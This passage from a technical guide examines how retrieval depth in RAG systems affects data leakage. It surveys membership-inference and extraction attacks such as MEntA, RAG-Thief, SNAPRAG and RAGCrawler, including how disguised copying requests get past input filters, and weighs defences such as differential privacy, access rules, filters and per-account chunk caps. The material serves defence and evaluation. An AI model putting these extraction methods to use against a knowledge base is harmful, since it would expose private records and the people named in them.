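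Those questions came from someone with a copy of the document, and an attacker who knows less will succeed less often. But the best retriever in the clinical test by Lee and colleagues still ranked the right report first for 64.3% of questions that described a case without quoting its report.

Extra chunks help this attacker little once the right record is in the prompt. This is consistent with Zeng and colleagues' finding that leaks of personal details didn't rise steadily with k.

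### Scoring a membership attack

A membership inference attack scores each candidate document based on the system's answers, and a higher score suggests that the document is in the knowledge base.

Researchers usually summarize the results as the area under a curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of stored documents that the attack correctly flags against the share of absent documents that it wrongly flags, as the cut-off score changes. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen stored document scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

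Many of the documents an attack flags may be absent from the knowledge base, even if the attack has a high AUC. In *Five Queries Are Enough*, the MEntA attack had an AUC of 0.936 on SciDocs, the collection of scientific papers. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of the absent documents, it found 62.3% of the stored ones. If an attacker checked 1,000 documents and only ten were in the knowledge base, the attack would flag about six correctly and about ten wrongly. If 500 were in the knowledge base, it would flag about 312 correctly and five wrongly.

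### Membership inference at different values of k

Naseh and colleagues and *Five Queries Are Enough* reached different conclusions about k from similar experiments. Both drew 1,000 stored and 1,000 absent documents from each of the SciDocs, NFCorpus and TREC-COVID collections, and both used Llama 3.1 8B as the generator when they varied k.

In the attack by Naseh and colleagues, the attacker asks 30 yes-or-no questions about a document, counts the correct replies and subtracts a penalty for each "I don't know". At k = 3, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.927 to 0.995 across four generators and the three collections. The AUC generally fell as k grew, as it did for two older attacks. Naseh and colleagues suggest that this was because the generator had difficulty with longer prompts.

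MEntA uses five broader questions and checks whether each answer contains at least one statement that follows from the document. Its AUC hardly changed between k = 3, 5, 10 and 20, and stayed near 0.94 on SciDocs. The proposed reason is that the signal remains strong as long as the target document is retrieved. In a separate test without retrieval, the AUC on SciDocs was 0.524, close to guessing. Retrieving three documents was therefore enough to produce nearly all of the signal.

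The scoring methods may explain part of the disagreement. Extra documents can turn a correct yes-or-no reply into a wrong one or an "I don't know", but a longer answer can include irrelevant material and still contain one statement that the target document supports.

In *BudgetLeak*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) found a third pattern in a system holding 8,000 patient-doctor conversations. As k grew, most attacks first improved because the system became more likely to retrieve the target, then got worse as less relevant conversations filled the prompt. The strongest attack, which compares answers written under different length limits, was right more than 97.2% of the time at every k from 2 to 20, while the others stayed below 76.1%.

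This attack is harder to use against an ordinary chat assistant because the attacker has to control the maximum answer length. The version Li and colleagues tested at different retrieval depths also assumes the attacker knows which retriever and generator the system uses. An owner can at least prevent customers from changing the length setting.

A simple formula accounts for all three patterns. Let *r* be the chance that the system retrieves the target if it is stored, *s* the chance of a revealing answer when the target is in the prompt, and *b* the chance of the same answer when it isn't. The difference between stored and absent documents is then:

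$$\text{signal}(k) = r(k)\,[s(k) - b(k)]$$

A larger k raises *r* but may lower *s*. In Naseh and colleagues' experiments, *r* was already at least 93% at k = 3, so a larger k could add little to it and mostly crowded the prompt. For MEntA, crowding seems to have had little effect on *s*. The rise and fall that Li and colleagues saw would occur if *r* increased first and *s* decreased later.

Lowering k can therefore strengthen a membership attack. For example, *r* might fall from 0.99 at k = 10 to 0.90 at k = 1. If *s* − *b* rises from 0.60 to 0.70 in the shorter prompt, the signal grows from 0.59 to 0.63. If *s* − *b* stays at 0.60, the signal falls to 0.54, which is still strong enough for an attacker who can ask several questions.

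Lowering k from 10 to 3 would make an attack somewhat more accurate, going by the results of Naseh and colleagues, or make no difference, going by those for MEntA. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that a very small k might hinder the weaker attacks, but they didn't test k = 1. Raising k to confuse the attacker is also a poor defence, because it exposes more of the collection to copying and has little effect on MEntA.

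### Testing a sample of sensitive records

An owner can test for both kinds of leak with about 100 sensitive records. For each record, a colleague writes a few questions in a customer's words, using only what an outsider might know. The system logs the record's rank for each question, and the owner counts how often the record falls within the top one, three, five and ten. The owner should repeat the test with different amounts of prior knowledge, from a name and a date to a full copy of the record. Someone also needs to check whether the answers reveal the sensitive fact in any wording.

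To test membership inference, the owner builds a second copy of the system without the 100 records and sends both copies the same questions. A reviewer who doesn't know which copy wrote an answer scores how closely it matches the record. The owner can then calculate an AUC at each k from these scores. Using the same records for both groups avoids the common problem that stored and absent documents may differ in age or subject. With 100 records, an AUC near 0.9 can vary by roughly 0.04 in either direction by chance, so a small difference in AUC between two values of k means little.

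Some records will score highly even when tested on the copy that lacks them. Naseh and colleagues saw this when the knowledge base held a very similar document, or when the generator could already answer the questions without retrieval. If a forwarded email repeats a ticket's text, deleting only the ticket won't stop the leak.

Short records may be harder to identify because, as Naseh and colleagues note, a document of two or three lines may not contain enough detail for 30 distinct questions. A brief password-reset ticket is therefore less at risk than a long patient history, although MEntA needs only five questions.

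### Hiding one record among many

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a system's output. Imagine two copies of the clinic's assistant, identical except that one lacks a certain patient's record. The assistant is differentially private if both copies are almost equally likely to give any particular answer. With *M* for the system, *D* and *D′* for the two knowledge bases, and *S* for any set of possible answers:

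$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller ε (epsilon) forces the two copies to behave more alike, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. The system needs some randomness to meet this condition, because otherwise any record that changed an answer would reveal its presence.

Ordinary retrieval doesn't meet this condition, however small k is. If the assistant drew one record at random from 10,000, chance would give each patient a lot of protection. But Zhang (2026) explains in *From One Query to Many* that top-k retrieval selects records for their relevance, so a small ratio of k to the size of the collection doesn't provide that protection. The violinist's record, for example, enters the prompt because the query describes it.

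Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, divide the retrieved records among many separate model calls. In their experiments, each call receives the question and one record, then votes for the next word of the answer. The software adds random noise to the vote counts and picks the winner. The better of their two designs uses this noisy vote only when too few calls agree with the word the model would write without any records.

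Changing one record changes at most one vote. That could reverse a two-to-one result from three calls, but it would hardly affect a 35-to-10 result from 50 calls, where the noise is also unlikely to change the winner. Retrieving more records can therefore improve privacy in this design, although each prompt still contains only one.

The next table shows the share of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly at one noise setting. The questions come from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each value of ε applies to a single answer.

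| ε | 30 records | 40 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 72% | 72% |
| 10 | 71% | 78% | 80% |
| 20 | 71% | 79% | 83% |

Using 50 records instead of 30 raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points. With less noise on each word, the number of records made almost no difference. At ε = 10, accuracy was 74%, 75% and 74%. Koga and colleagues explain that extra records reduce the effect of the noise but also add calls that are given irrelevant records and may vote for the wrong word.

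Stronger privacy (smaller ε) lowered accuracy considerably. The best accuracy across all settings tested fell from 87% at ε = 40 to 80% at ε = 10 and 72% at ε = 5. Across the models and question sets, the method usually beat the same model without retrieval only when ε was about 10 or higher.

These tests also favoured the method because Koga and colleagues left out questions with fewer than 20 relevant documents, since changing one document could then change the answer a great deal. If only one ticket explains an unusual error code, it has one vote among 50, and the fix will probably not appear in the answer. Limiting the influence of a single document protects a patient's unique diagnosis, but it also removes the kind of answer the support assistant is meant to give.

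*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces how much information needs protection. Its system retrieves 80 documents and writes a separate answer from each. It then adds noise while selecting keywords that occur in many of those answers, and writes the reply in a final call that uses only the question and the keywords.

On 100 search questions, Llama 3.2 3B's score for word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100, rose from 21.67 without retrieval to 22.55 at ε = 2 and 25.18 at ε = 8. At ε = 1, the system did the same as or worse than a model without retrieval.

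Tang and colleagues also varied the number of documents at ε = 3. Results were flat from 10 to 40 documents, improved up to 80 and then levelled off. Any benefit therefore required a value of k that would be excessive in an ordinary system. Using 80 documents requires 81 model calls for each question, although most have short prompts.

### How much protection the guarantee gives

In the guessing game from the first section, ε limits the share of correct guesses that an attacker can make after one answer, if we ignore δ:

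$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The limit is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 99.995% at ε = 10. Koga and colleagues' system became useful at ε = 10, where the guarantee rules out almost nothing. At ε = 1, where the guarantee would give meaningful protection, Tang and colleagues' system gained nothing from its documents.

Protection in practice can be much better than the limit. Koga and colleagues tried an older membership attack on medical conversations, and its AUC fell to about 0.5 at ε = 10. But one failed attack is weak evidence that others will fail. When *Five Queries Are Enough* tested a defence that adds noise of this general kind, the AUC of the 30-question attack, cut to five questions, fell from 0.756 to 0.518 on NFCorpus, while MEntA's fell only from 0.989 to 0.913.

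The guarantee also weakens with every answer. Under the basic rule Zhang describes, 100 answers at ε = 10 have a combined ε of 1,000. The guarantee also covers only one document at a time, so if a system gives each record ε = 10, a patient with 20 records has a guarantee of only ε = 200. An interface that shows its sources breaks the guarantee altogether, because users can see that those records are in the collection.

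Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, handle repeated questions by giving each document its own privacy allowance. Each question to which the document is relevant enough uses up part of that allowance, and the system stops using the document when the allowance runs out. They report that this method can answer hundreds of questions at a total ε of about 10, whereas repeating the earlier method might need a total ε of 1,000 for reasonable accuracy.

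This works best when different questions need different documents. Wu and colleagues looked at the top 50 documents for each of 100 general-knowledge questions and found that most appeared for only one or two questions. But customers of the support assistant would ask about the same faults repeatedly. According to Zhang, the reported setting lets a document contribute to just one answer, so the best ticket on stalled backups could not be used again after the first customer's question.

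Another approach creates an artificial knowledge base once, with noise, and answers every question from it. Zhang describes one such system, DP-SynRAG, with ε = 10 for the entire collection. Its privacy guarantee stays the same for any k and any number of questions, as long as the system never reads the original records again. Customers cannot get any details that the artificial texts lost.

### When to remove a record or restrict access

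A smaller k helps against harm that grows with each record copied, such as a rival collecting enough tickets to build a competing assistant. It is the wrong protection for information that could do serious damage through a single answer, such as a password, an unannounced merger or a patient's diagnosis. It is also the wrong protection for any document whose mere presence is sensitive, such as a patient's file at an addiction clinic.

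If customers don't need such a record, the owner should remove it from the knowledge base, along with any copies in other documents. If some users do need it, access rules applied before retrieval can keep it out of everyone else's prompts.

Often only part of a record is sensitive. A ticket about a security breach may still be useful without the customer's name, the date and the details of the stolen data. Removing only the name may not be enough, because someone who knows about the incident could recognize it from what remains. The owner should therefore repeat the retrieval and membership tests on the edited version.

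Differential privacy is better suited to information that appears in dozens of records, such as which treatment usually works for a common injury. Before using it, an owner should count how many records support a typical answer. If the answer usually depends on one record, as with most of the support assistant's tickets, the noise it adds will hide the answer from customers too.

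## Limiting exposure by means other than a smaller k

Lowering k from 10 to 5 removes five tickets from every prompt, whether the question comes from a customer with a stalled backup or a rival copying the collection. Other controls can treat the two differently, because an attacker may send unusual queries, ask for long passages to be copied, or retrieve many more distinct tickets than a customer needs. Some components that owners add to improve answers also affect how much data leaks, and a few can increase the leakage.

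### Access rules before the search

An access rule limits which chunks the retriever can search for a given user. Each chunk carries a label listing who may read it, and the system checks the label against the user's login. With *A*(*u*) for the chunks that user *u* may read:

$$D_k(q, u) = \text{the } k \text{ chunks } d \in A(u) \text{ with the highest } \mathrm{sim}(q, d)$$

Suppose 300 of the support assistant's 1,000 tickets describe security breaches at particular companies, and each company may search only the 700 general tickets and its own breach reports. A company with two breach reports can retrieve at most 702 tickets, however many questions it asks and whatever k is. A question that exactly describes another company's breach still can't bring the ticket about it into the prompt.

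The access rule has to apply before ranking. If the system ranks all 1,000 tickets and then removes the forbidden ones, three of the top five may disappear and leave the customer with two. The customer could also infer from an unusually thin answer that a forbidden ticket matched the question. Telling the generator to keep certain tickets secret is much weaker than filtering them out, because their text is already in the prompt. If the system stores old answers for reuse, it needs the same rule there, or one company may receive an answer written from another's tickets.

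If the labels are right, honest customers lose only the answers that depend on forbidden tickets. But the rule does not stop a customer from copying the 700 tickets they are entitled to read. Blocking suspicious users is risky because attack queries can closely resemble legitimate ones, according to *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*.

### Similarity thresholds

A similarity threshold makes k a maximum, because a chunk enters the prompt only if its score is at least τ (tau):

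$$\text{chunks in the prompt} = \min\big(k,\ \text{number of chunks with } \mathrm{sim}(q, d) \ge \tau\big)$$

A question about stalled backups may have ten good matches and fill every place. A nonsense query may have none, so it retrieves nothing.

In their 2026 benchmark, Qi and colleagues raised the threshold step by step against six attacks and measured what share of the chunks each attack retrieved were not repeats. A threshold of 0 changed nothing, because nearly all the scores were positive. At 0.3, the share dropped sharply for four of the attacks. At 0.5 and 0.7, it was close to zero for nearly all the attacks, but recall for honest questions also fell considerably between 0.3 and 0.7.

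The four attacks that were weakened most by a threshold of 0.3 use random text or text optimized to reach unexplored parts of the collection. Scores for two of them clustered around 0.2. The other two attacks use natural sentences about the collection's subject, and their scores centred on 0.4. A threshold high enough to block those queries will also block many legitimate ones.

Averages over four collections show the same split. With a threshold, the share of distinct chunks fell from 60.9% to 24.0% for DGEA, which uses optimized text, but only from 26.5% to 22.4% for CopyBreak, which continues passages it has already extracted. The share rose from 24.5% to 31.3% for IKEA, a 2025 attack by Yuhao Wang and colleagues that uses ordinary-looking questions. The measure divides by the number of retrieved chunks, which a threshold also lowers, so this rise may come from the measure.

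A threshold from one system may be useless in another, because embedding models and databases use different scoring scales. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one attack retrieved 88.8% of the maximum possible number of different emails despite a threshold of 0.75.

To set a threshold, an owner can run honest test questions and log the score of the ticket that contains the answer. If 5% of those tickets score below 0.46, a threshold of 0.46 removes the evidence for up to 5% of the questions. In the invented figures for k = 10, having the evidence raises the chance of a correct answer from 18% to 88%, so losing it for 5% of questions would lower accuracy by about 3.5 points. Halving k from 10 to 5 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. The loss from the threshold would be smaller where it also removed distractors.

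### Choosing k for each question

Some questions need more evidence than others, so some systems choose k separately for each question. *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA* (2025) describes Adaptive-k, which uses the pattern of similarity scores to set the number of chunks in one pass. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026) uses a statistical test to find where the ranked list changes from relevant chunks to irrelevant ones.

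Other methods estimate k from the question instead. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) trains a classifier to predict how many documents a question needs. *Pre-retrieval Query Clustering for Adaptive Top-k Document Retrieval in RAG Systems* (2026) also estimates k before the search, on the grounds that score patterns vary with the embedding model and the collection. It cites an earlier method that cut 40 candidates to about 16 on average while preserving answer quality.

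Choosing k separately for each query may gain little over a well-chosen fixed k. *Bridging Semantic Gaps in RAG through Generated Context Knowledge Fusion* (2026) tested several fixed values on three sets of general-knowledge questions. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one averaged 63.5% at k = 5, 64.0% at k = 10, 64.3% at k = 20 and 63.7% at k = 50. When the system chose k itself, k averaged 24.3, 18.7 and 15.2 on the three sets. An owner worried about leakage might prefer a fixed k of 5, which scored 0.8 points below the best fixed setting and would put far fewer chunks into each prompt. Adaptive-k was also sometimes less accurate than a fixed amount of text, although finding the best fixed amount takes testing.

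These methods all aim to improve answers or lower costs, and their published results cover accuracy, tokens and delay rather than leakage. An attacker can ask broad questions that lead the system to choose a large k. If the system retrieves four tickets per query on average but allows up to 20, 60 queries could retrieve 1,200 tickets rather than 240. The owner should therefore set a firm maximum and calculate exposure from that maximum rather than the average.

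### Reranking and diversity

A reranker changes which chunks the generator receives but not how many. Zhang and colleagues compared systems with and without a reranker, using six generators, and found only tiny differences. The correlation between having a reranker and leakage was −0.186 (p = 0.117), weak enough to be chance. Having a reranker also correlated only weakly with retrieval variety and trigger rate.

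Diversity-based selection avoids filling the prompt with near-duplicates. A common method is maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced in 1998. It picks chunks one at a time from a pool *P* of candidates. With *S* for the chunks already picked and λ for a weight between 0 and 1, the next pick is:

$$\arg\max_{d \in P \setminus S}\Big[\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(q, d) - (1 - \lambda)\max_{s \in S}\mathrm{sim}(d, s)\Big]$$

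Suppose λ is 0.5 and the system has already picked one ticket about stalled backups. A near-copy of that ticket has a similarity of 0.80 to the question and 0.95 to the first ticket, so it scores −0.075. A different ticket has a similarity of 0.70 to the question and 0.40 to the first ticket, so it scores 0.15, and the system adds it to the prompt instead.

In LeakDojo, this method leaked slightly less than plain nearest-neighbour selection. Zhang and colleagues suggest that nearest neighbours overlap more and so expose sensitive text repeatedly, but this is doubtful because their main leakage score counts each chunk only once. More varied results could give an attacker more new tickets per query, so an owner shouldn't rely on this method as a defence. It helps answers when the evidence lies in different kinds of tickets, but it can remove one of two similar tickets that the answer needs.

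### Query rewriting

Many systems use a language model to correct or clarify the customer's question before the search. In multi-query retrieval, the system writes several versions of the question, searches with each and merges the ranked lists. Owners sometimes expect rewriting to protect the collection too, because it can remove an attacker's instructions.

Yao and colleagues tested both methods on their four collections, with 1,000 queries per attack. Multi-query retrieval used three versions of each question. The table shows average coverage.

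| Attack | Neither | Query rewriting | Multi-query retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGCrawler | 69.0% | 74.1% | 69.5% |
| IKEA | 46.6% | 46.7% | 46.1% |
| RAG-Thief | 15.2% | 57.9% | 40.8% |

Neither method gave meaningful protection against any of the three attacks, and rewriting nearly quadrupled RAG-Thief's coverage. Yao and colleagues explain that the rewriter removed that attack's obvious copying instructions, which made the generator less likely to refuse. When the generator refuses, they count no documents towards coverage. Without those instructions, the answers probably contained less word-for-word text, so coverage may overstate the harm. For RAGCrawler, which doesn't use such instructions, rewriting raised coverage on three collections and lowered it on one.

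Zhang and colleagues' rewriter writes several queries, including some that split the question into parts. They report that it consistently raised average retrieval variety, but their detailed results are mixed. With ordinary benchmark questions, adding the rewriter to a system with a reranker raised variety from 51.7% to about 69% on the medical collection and from 84.0% to 89.3% on the financial one, but variety fell from 82.6% to 79.3% on the scientific abstracts. Average leakage changed by less than three points on all three collections.

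The rewriter sometimes hindered attacks. RAG-Thief's average variety on the medical collection fell from 46.3% to 29.5% across eight generators, possibly because the rewriter turned different queries into similar ones. An owner who adds a rewriter should therefore rerun the coverage test with several attacks.

### Agents that search several times

In an agent, a language model decides when to search and writes the search queries. It may search once for a simple question and many times for a complicated one. If it runs *m* searches for one request, the effective depth is the number of different chunks they return together:

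$$k_{\text{eff}} = \left|\,\bigcup_{i=1}^{m} D_k(q_i)\right| \le mk$$

Suppose a customer asks whether a backup fault could have caused last month's login errors. The support assistant runs four searches at k = 5:

| Search | Tickets returned | Already retrieved | New | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled backups | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Backup fix and side effects | 5 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Login errors | 5 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
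| Login errors after an update | 5 | 3 | 2 | 14 |

Not counting duplicates, the effective depth is 14, almost three times the setting. If every request worked this way, 60 requests could retrieve 840 different tickets instead of 300. An attacker may do better than a customer, because a request about four unrelated products leads to searches that hardly overlap. At 20 new tickets per request, 50 requests would retrieve all 1,000.

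An agent also makes the search harder for an attacker to steer. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker's words don't reach the retriever directly. The agent has to choose the right tool and then write a suitable query, and it may fail at either step. The 2026 benchmark by Qi and colleagues leaves agents to future work, so an owner has to measure which of the two effects is larger in their own system.

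The log should record every search as well as every customer request. Limiting searches per request keeps *m* small, but it can stop the agent before it finds the second half of an answer. Limiting the number of different chunks per request is less restrictive, because the agent can keep searching as long as it mostly finds tickets it already has.

### Summaries and altered collections

A summarizer shortens the retrieved chunks before they reach the generator. The number of chunks stays the same, but the generator has less of each one to copy. Zhang and colleagues' summarizer keeps only the passages relevant to the question and, where possible, copies them word for word.

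They measured its effect on leakage and on faithfulness, which is a language model's rating of how well the retrieved text supports the answer. The table averages their results for six generators that already had a reranker and a rewriter.

| Collection | Leakage without | Leakage with | Faithfulness without | Faithfulness with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific abstracts) | 6.4% | 0.6% | 64.4% | 35.2% |
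| NFCorpus (medical) | 11.4% | 7.7% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| FiQA (finance) | 17.6% | 6.8% | 71.2% | 61.0% |

On the scientific abstracts, the summarizer removed about nine-tenths of the leakage but almost halved faithfulness. On the medical collection, however, leakage rose slightly with the generators Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.

A simpler method is to instruct the generator to summarize the retrieved text instead of repeating it. In the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, this cut the word overlap between answers and retrieved text for one attack from 100% to 4.2% on a Vietnamese medical collection, but only from 60.7% to 36.1% on a Chinese collection. Coverage hardly changes, and a rival can still use a clear summary of a repair.

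Another option is to rewrite the whole collection once, before anyone searches it. Qi and colleagues tested SAGE, a method that replaces each document with a new text of similar meaning. It lowered the average similarity in meaning between answers and retrieved text to 53.1%, a lower figure than they found for the other methods they compared that act on the text or the answer. Rewriting a collection of 1,300 entries about Pokémon took about two hours and cost $1.60. They estimate that rewriting 517,000 Enron emails would take more than ten days and cost about $6,100. Rewriting 1,000 tickets would cost little, but an engineer would have to check that the new texts kept every error code and command.

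*Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* describes a system that multiplies every chunk's vector and every query's vector by the same random matrix, leaving the text unchanged. The multiplication roughly preserves the distances between vectors, so searches still find relevant chunks, though not always the same ones as before.

In a test with multi-step questions, chunk recovery under an attack like RAG-Thief fell from 60% to 3%, while the share of exactly correct answers fell only from 12.5% to 11.3%. These results are weak evidence for an ordinary assistant because they come from a design in which retrieved text adjusts the probability of each next word instead of going into the prompt. By the same measure, a model with no knowledge base "recovered" 30% of the chunk text, so the measure also counts text that didn't come from the collection.

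### Input and output filters

An input filter checks the query before retrieval, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Both can stop retrieved text from reaching the attacker without reducing k.

Input filters work well against open requests to copy. In one LeakDojo test, a language model removed such instructions from the query and passed on the rest. This cut leakage under the Pirates of the RAG attack from 48.7% to 0.2% on the financial collection. When Zhang and colleagues disguised the copying request as an ordinary task, leakage rose again, to as much as 59.6%. Adding an output filter lowered the maximum to 30.0%.

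How much a filter reduces leakage depends on its type. Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta that screens text for harmful content, left the leakage from the undisguised attack at 48.7%. Prompt Guard 2, which screens for injected instructions, cut it to 12.4%. A request to repeat a repair ticket isn't harmful in the usual sense, so a general safety filter is unlikely to block it.

Coşğun and colleagues put Llama Guard 3 on the input and output of their five targets and ran SNAPRAG against them. A blocked query still counted towards the attacker's budget, which was 2,000 queries for the first three targets and 1,000 for the other two.

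| Collection | Queries blocked | Extraction rate without guard | Extraction rate with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 16.7% | 69.7% | 58.0% |
| Wikipedia | 40.8% | 68.5% | 50.7% |
| Neural Bridge | 10.8% | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| TREC-COVID | 6.7% | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| SciDocs | 1.2% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

The attacker recovered half the collection even when the guard blocked 40% of the queries. Blocking individual queries mostly just reduces the number that get through, so it helps more when the attacker can send only a few.

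Output filters can get weaker as k grows. The one in LeakDojo blocks an answer if its ROUGE-L F1 score against the retrieved text exceeds 0.5. Suppose a filter of this kind compares the answer with all k chunks together, and the answer perfectly copies *j* of them. If the chunks are of equal length and have no words in common, precision is 1 and recall is *j*/*k*, so:

$$F_1 = \frac{2j}{k + j}$$

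At k = 5, one copied ticket scores 0.33 and passes, while two score 0.57 and trigger the filter. At k = 10, three tickets copied in full score 0.46 and pass. Measuring recall for each ticket separately, as in the leakage tests, avoids this problem.

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) introduces CanaryRAG, which puts marker tokens into the retrieved documents to detect copying at runtime. CanaryRAG reduced extraction substantially more than earlier defences, with a negligible effect on answers and speed. It is designed to prevent large-scale copying, so it doesn't cover membership inference or guarantee the privacy of any single fact.

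Filters are least effective against attackers who ask only ordinary questions. A language model that Yao and colleagues used to detect malicious intent flagged just 1.07% of RAGCrawler's queries. They argue that the suspicious pattern lies in the whole series of questions, so a defence has to examine the series. Stricter filters would also block more honest customers, who may have good reason to ask for the exact wording of a command or an error message. The owner should include such requests in the test questions and count how many the filter rejects.

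### Rate limits

A rate limit restricts the number of queries, N, and therefore the maximum number of documents an account can retrieve, kN. Its effect depends on when the count restarts. If the limit is 60 questions a day instead of 60 in total, an account can retrieve up to 300 tickets every day at k = 5.

At 60 queries a day, SNAPRAG would need 4 to 17 days to extract half of one of the 1,000-document collections. RAGCrawler would need 10 to 68 days to cover 70%. A daily limit therefore gives the owner time to notice an attack, but it won't stop a patient attacker if nobody checks the logs.

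A limit on requests burdens the busiest customers. An administrator dealing with a serious failure may ask more questions in an afternoon than in the previous three months. The system's owner can use past usage to set the limit above what nearly all customers need, and send anyone who reaches it to an engineer. If an agent does the retrieval, the limit should apply to its searches as well as to customers' requests.

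### A cap on different chunks per account

A rate limit treats the tenth question about one fault like a first question about a new one, although the repeat may expose nothing new. A cap on distinct chunks counts what the attacker wants. The system keeps a list of every chunk that has entered a prompt for an account. Chunks already on the list remain available, but once the list reaches *C* chunks, the system adds no more. So:

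$$\text{coverage by one account} \le \frac{C}{D}$$

This limit holds for any k, any number of queries and any method of attack. It also covers agents, as long as the system updates the list after every search.

Suppose the owner sets a cap of 100 different tickets. A customer who asks 60 questions about the same few products might retrieve 80 different tickets and never reach the cap. Without the cap, an attacker with 60 queries at k = 5 could retrieve up to 300 different tickets, or about 260 with random draws. The cap limits the attacker to 100. Raising k to 10 lets the attacker reach the cap in as few as 10 queries instead of 20, but does not yield more tickets.

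With a cap, the owner can choose k mainly for answer quality, but a larger k uses up an honest customer's allowance faster. If each question retrieves an average of two new tickets at k = 5 and four at k = 10, the customer reaches a 100-ticket cap after 50 questions at k = 5 and after 25 at k = 10. The list of tickets counted toward the cap has to include every ticket in the prompt, even those the answer didn't use, because a later answer to the same attacker might reveal them.

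A customer who has reached the cap can still get help with familiar faults, but a new fault may need a ticket that isn't on the list. The system should then pass the question to an engineer instead of generating an answer without that ticket. If the count restarts every three months, one account can reach 400 tickets in a year. If a collection has overlapping chunks or repeated documents, counting source documents or distinct text is more accurate than counting chunk identifiers. The list also needs protection because it records which problems each customer has had.

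A cap doesn't prevent an attack on a single record, because that record needs only one place on the list. *Five Queries Are Enough* proposes, but does not test, a control for that case. When the system retrieves the same document repeatedly within a short time, it could ask for stronger proof of identity, refuse temporarily or give shorter, less specific answers. Customers with a persistent fault would also trigger the control, because their follow-up questions keep retrieving the same ticket.

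Several accounts weaken a cap, because each has its own allowance. With *A* accounts, combined coverage can reach:

$$\min\left(1, \frac{AC}{D}\right)$$

With a cap of 100 tickets per account, ten accounts could retrieve all 1,000 tickets if their lists didn't overlap. If each account retrieved 100 tickets at random, ten accounts would cover about 65% of the collection and 22 would cover 90%. An attacker who compares results across accounts can reduce the overlap and cover more of the collection than random retrieval would.

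The owner can make extra accounts harder to get by tying the allowance to a paying company or a verified contract instead of an email address. Ten free accounts may take minutes to create with email addresses alone, but if the owner sells the assistant only under contract, copying the whole collection would require at least ten companies to cooperate. All the employees of one company would share an allowance, so it has to be large enough for honest use. The owner can also monitor which tickets new accounts retrieve between them. Customers with the same product tend to need the same popular tickets, so a group of accounts that retrieves many tickets with hardly any in common is worth investigating.

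## Choosing the number: a procedure and a worked case

A cap on distinct chunks limits what one account can retrieve at any k, but many systems have no such cap, and an owner who sets one still has to pick a k. The steps are:

1. Classify the contents and list who may read each part.
2. Build a test set from real questions.
3. Measure accuracy at several values of k.
4. Run an authorised extraction test on a copy of the system that contains marked dummy records.
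5. Plot accuracy against the number of distinct chunks exposed.
6. Take the smallest k whose accuracy is within a stated tolerance of the best.
7. Set limits on queries and on distinct chunks per account.
8. Repeat the tests after any change of generator, retriever or chunking.

Classification comes first because it can make later steps unnecessary. For example, the owner of a public manual can skip the extraction test. Patient records need access rules before any value of k is safe.

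### Classifying the contents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) lists the main security risks for applications built on language models. One entry, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, advises owners to tag and classify the data in a knowledge base, and to review the combined collection whenever they merge data from different sources. It also recommends a database that checks permissions and keeps different user groups' data apart, but it gives no value for k.

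OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list in August. According to Invicti, a security software company, this entry moved from eighth place to ninth but its scope did not change, so the 2025 advice is still a reasonable starting point.

To choose k, the owner needs to classify each text as already public, valuable mainly in bulk, or harmful if even one record leaks. A smaller k helps mainly with texts that are valuable in bulk, such as most repair tickets. The owner needs to classify each chunk by its most sensitive sentence, because the generator receives the whole chunk.

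### Questions from real use

The test set should come from questions customers have asked, in roughly the same proportions. An engineer adds the correct answers and evidence labels. The engineer also adds some questions the knowledge base can't answer, to test whether the assistant admits it doesn't know.

Many teams generate their test questions instead. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) describes an industry deployment in which software wrote each question from a support article and treated that article as the correct result, so no manual labelling was needed. But a question written from an article is likely to share its wording and to need only that article. Both make retrieval look easier than it is for real customers, so such a test may favour too small a k.

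In *AutoRAG*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that automatically compares combinations of retrievers, rerankers and other components. Their comparison used 107 questions that GPT-4 helped to write and people then reviewed. All the questions came from 13 papers in a collection of 423, and k stayed at five throughout. An owner who uses such a tool has to make sure it also varies k.

The owner should record retrieval and answer quality separately, because the k that is best for one may not be best for the other. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the system retrieved the right evidence for 72.6% of questions at k = 2 and 83.4% at k = 5, but its answers, scored by their word overlap with the correct ones, were best at k = 3.

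### How many questions are enough

A measured accuracy depends partly on which questions happened to be in the test. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. For accuracy *p* measured with *n* questions:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If measured accuracy is 80% on 400 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400), or 2 percentage points. The true accuracy is probably within two standard errors of the measured one, so between about 76% and 84%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, or 1,600.

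With 107 questions, the standard error at 80% accuracy is 3.9 points. The real uncertainty may be larger if many questions come from the same document, because a document that the retriever handles badly can affect all of its questions.

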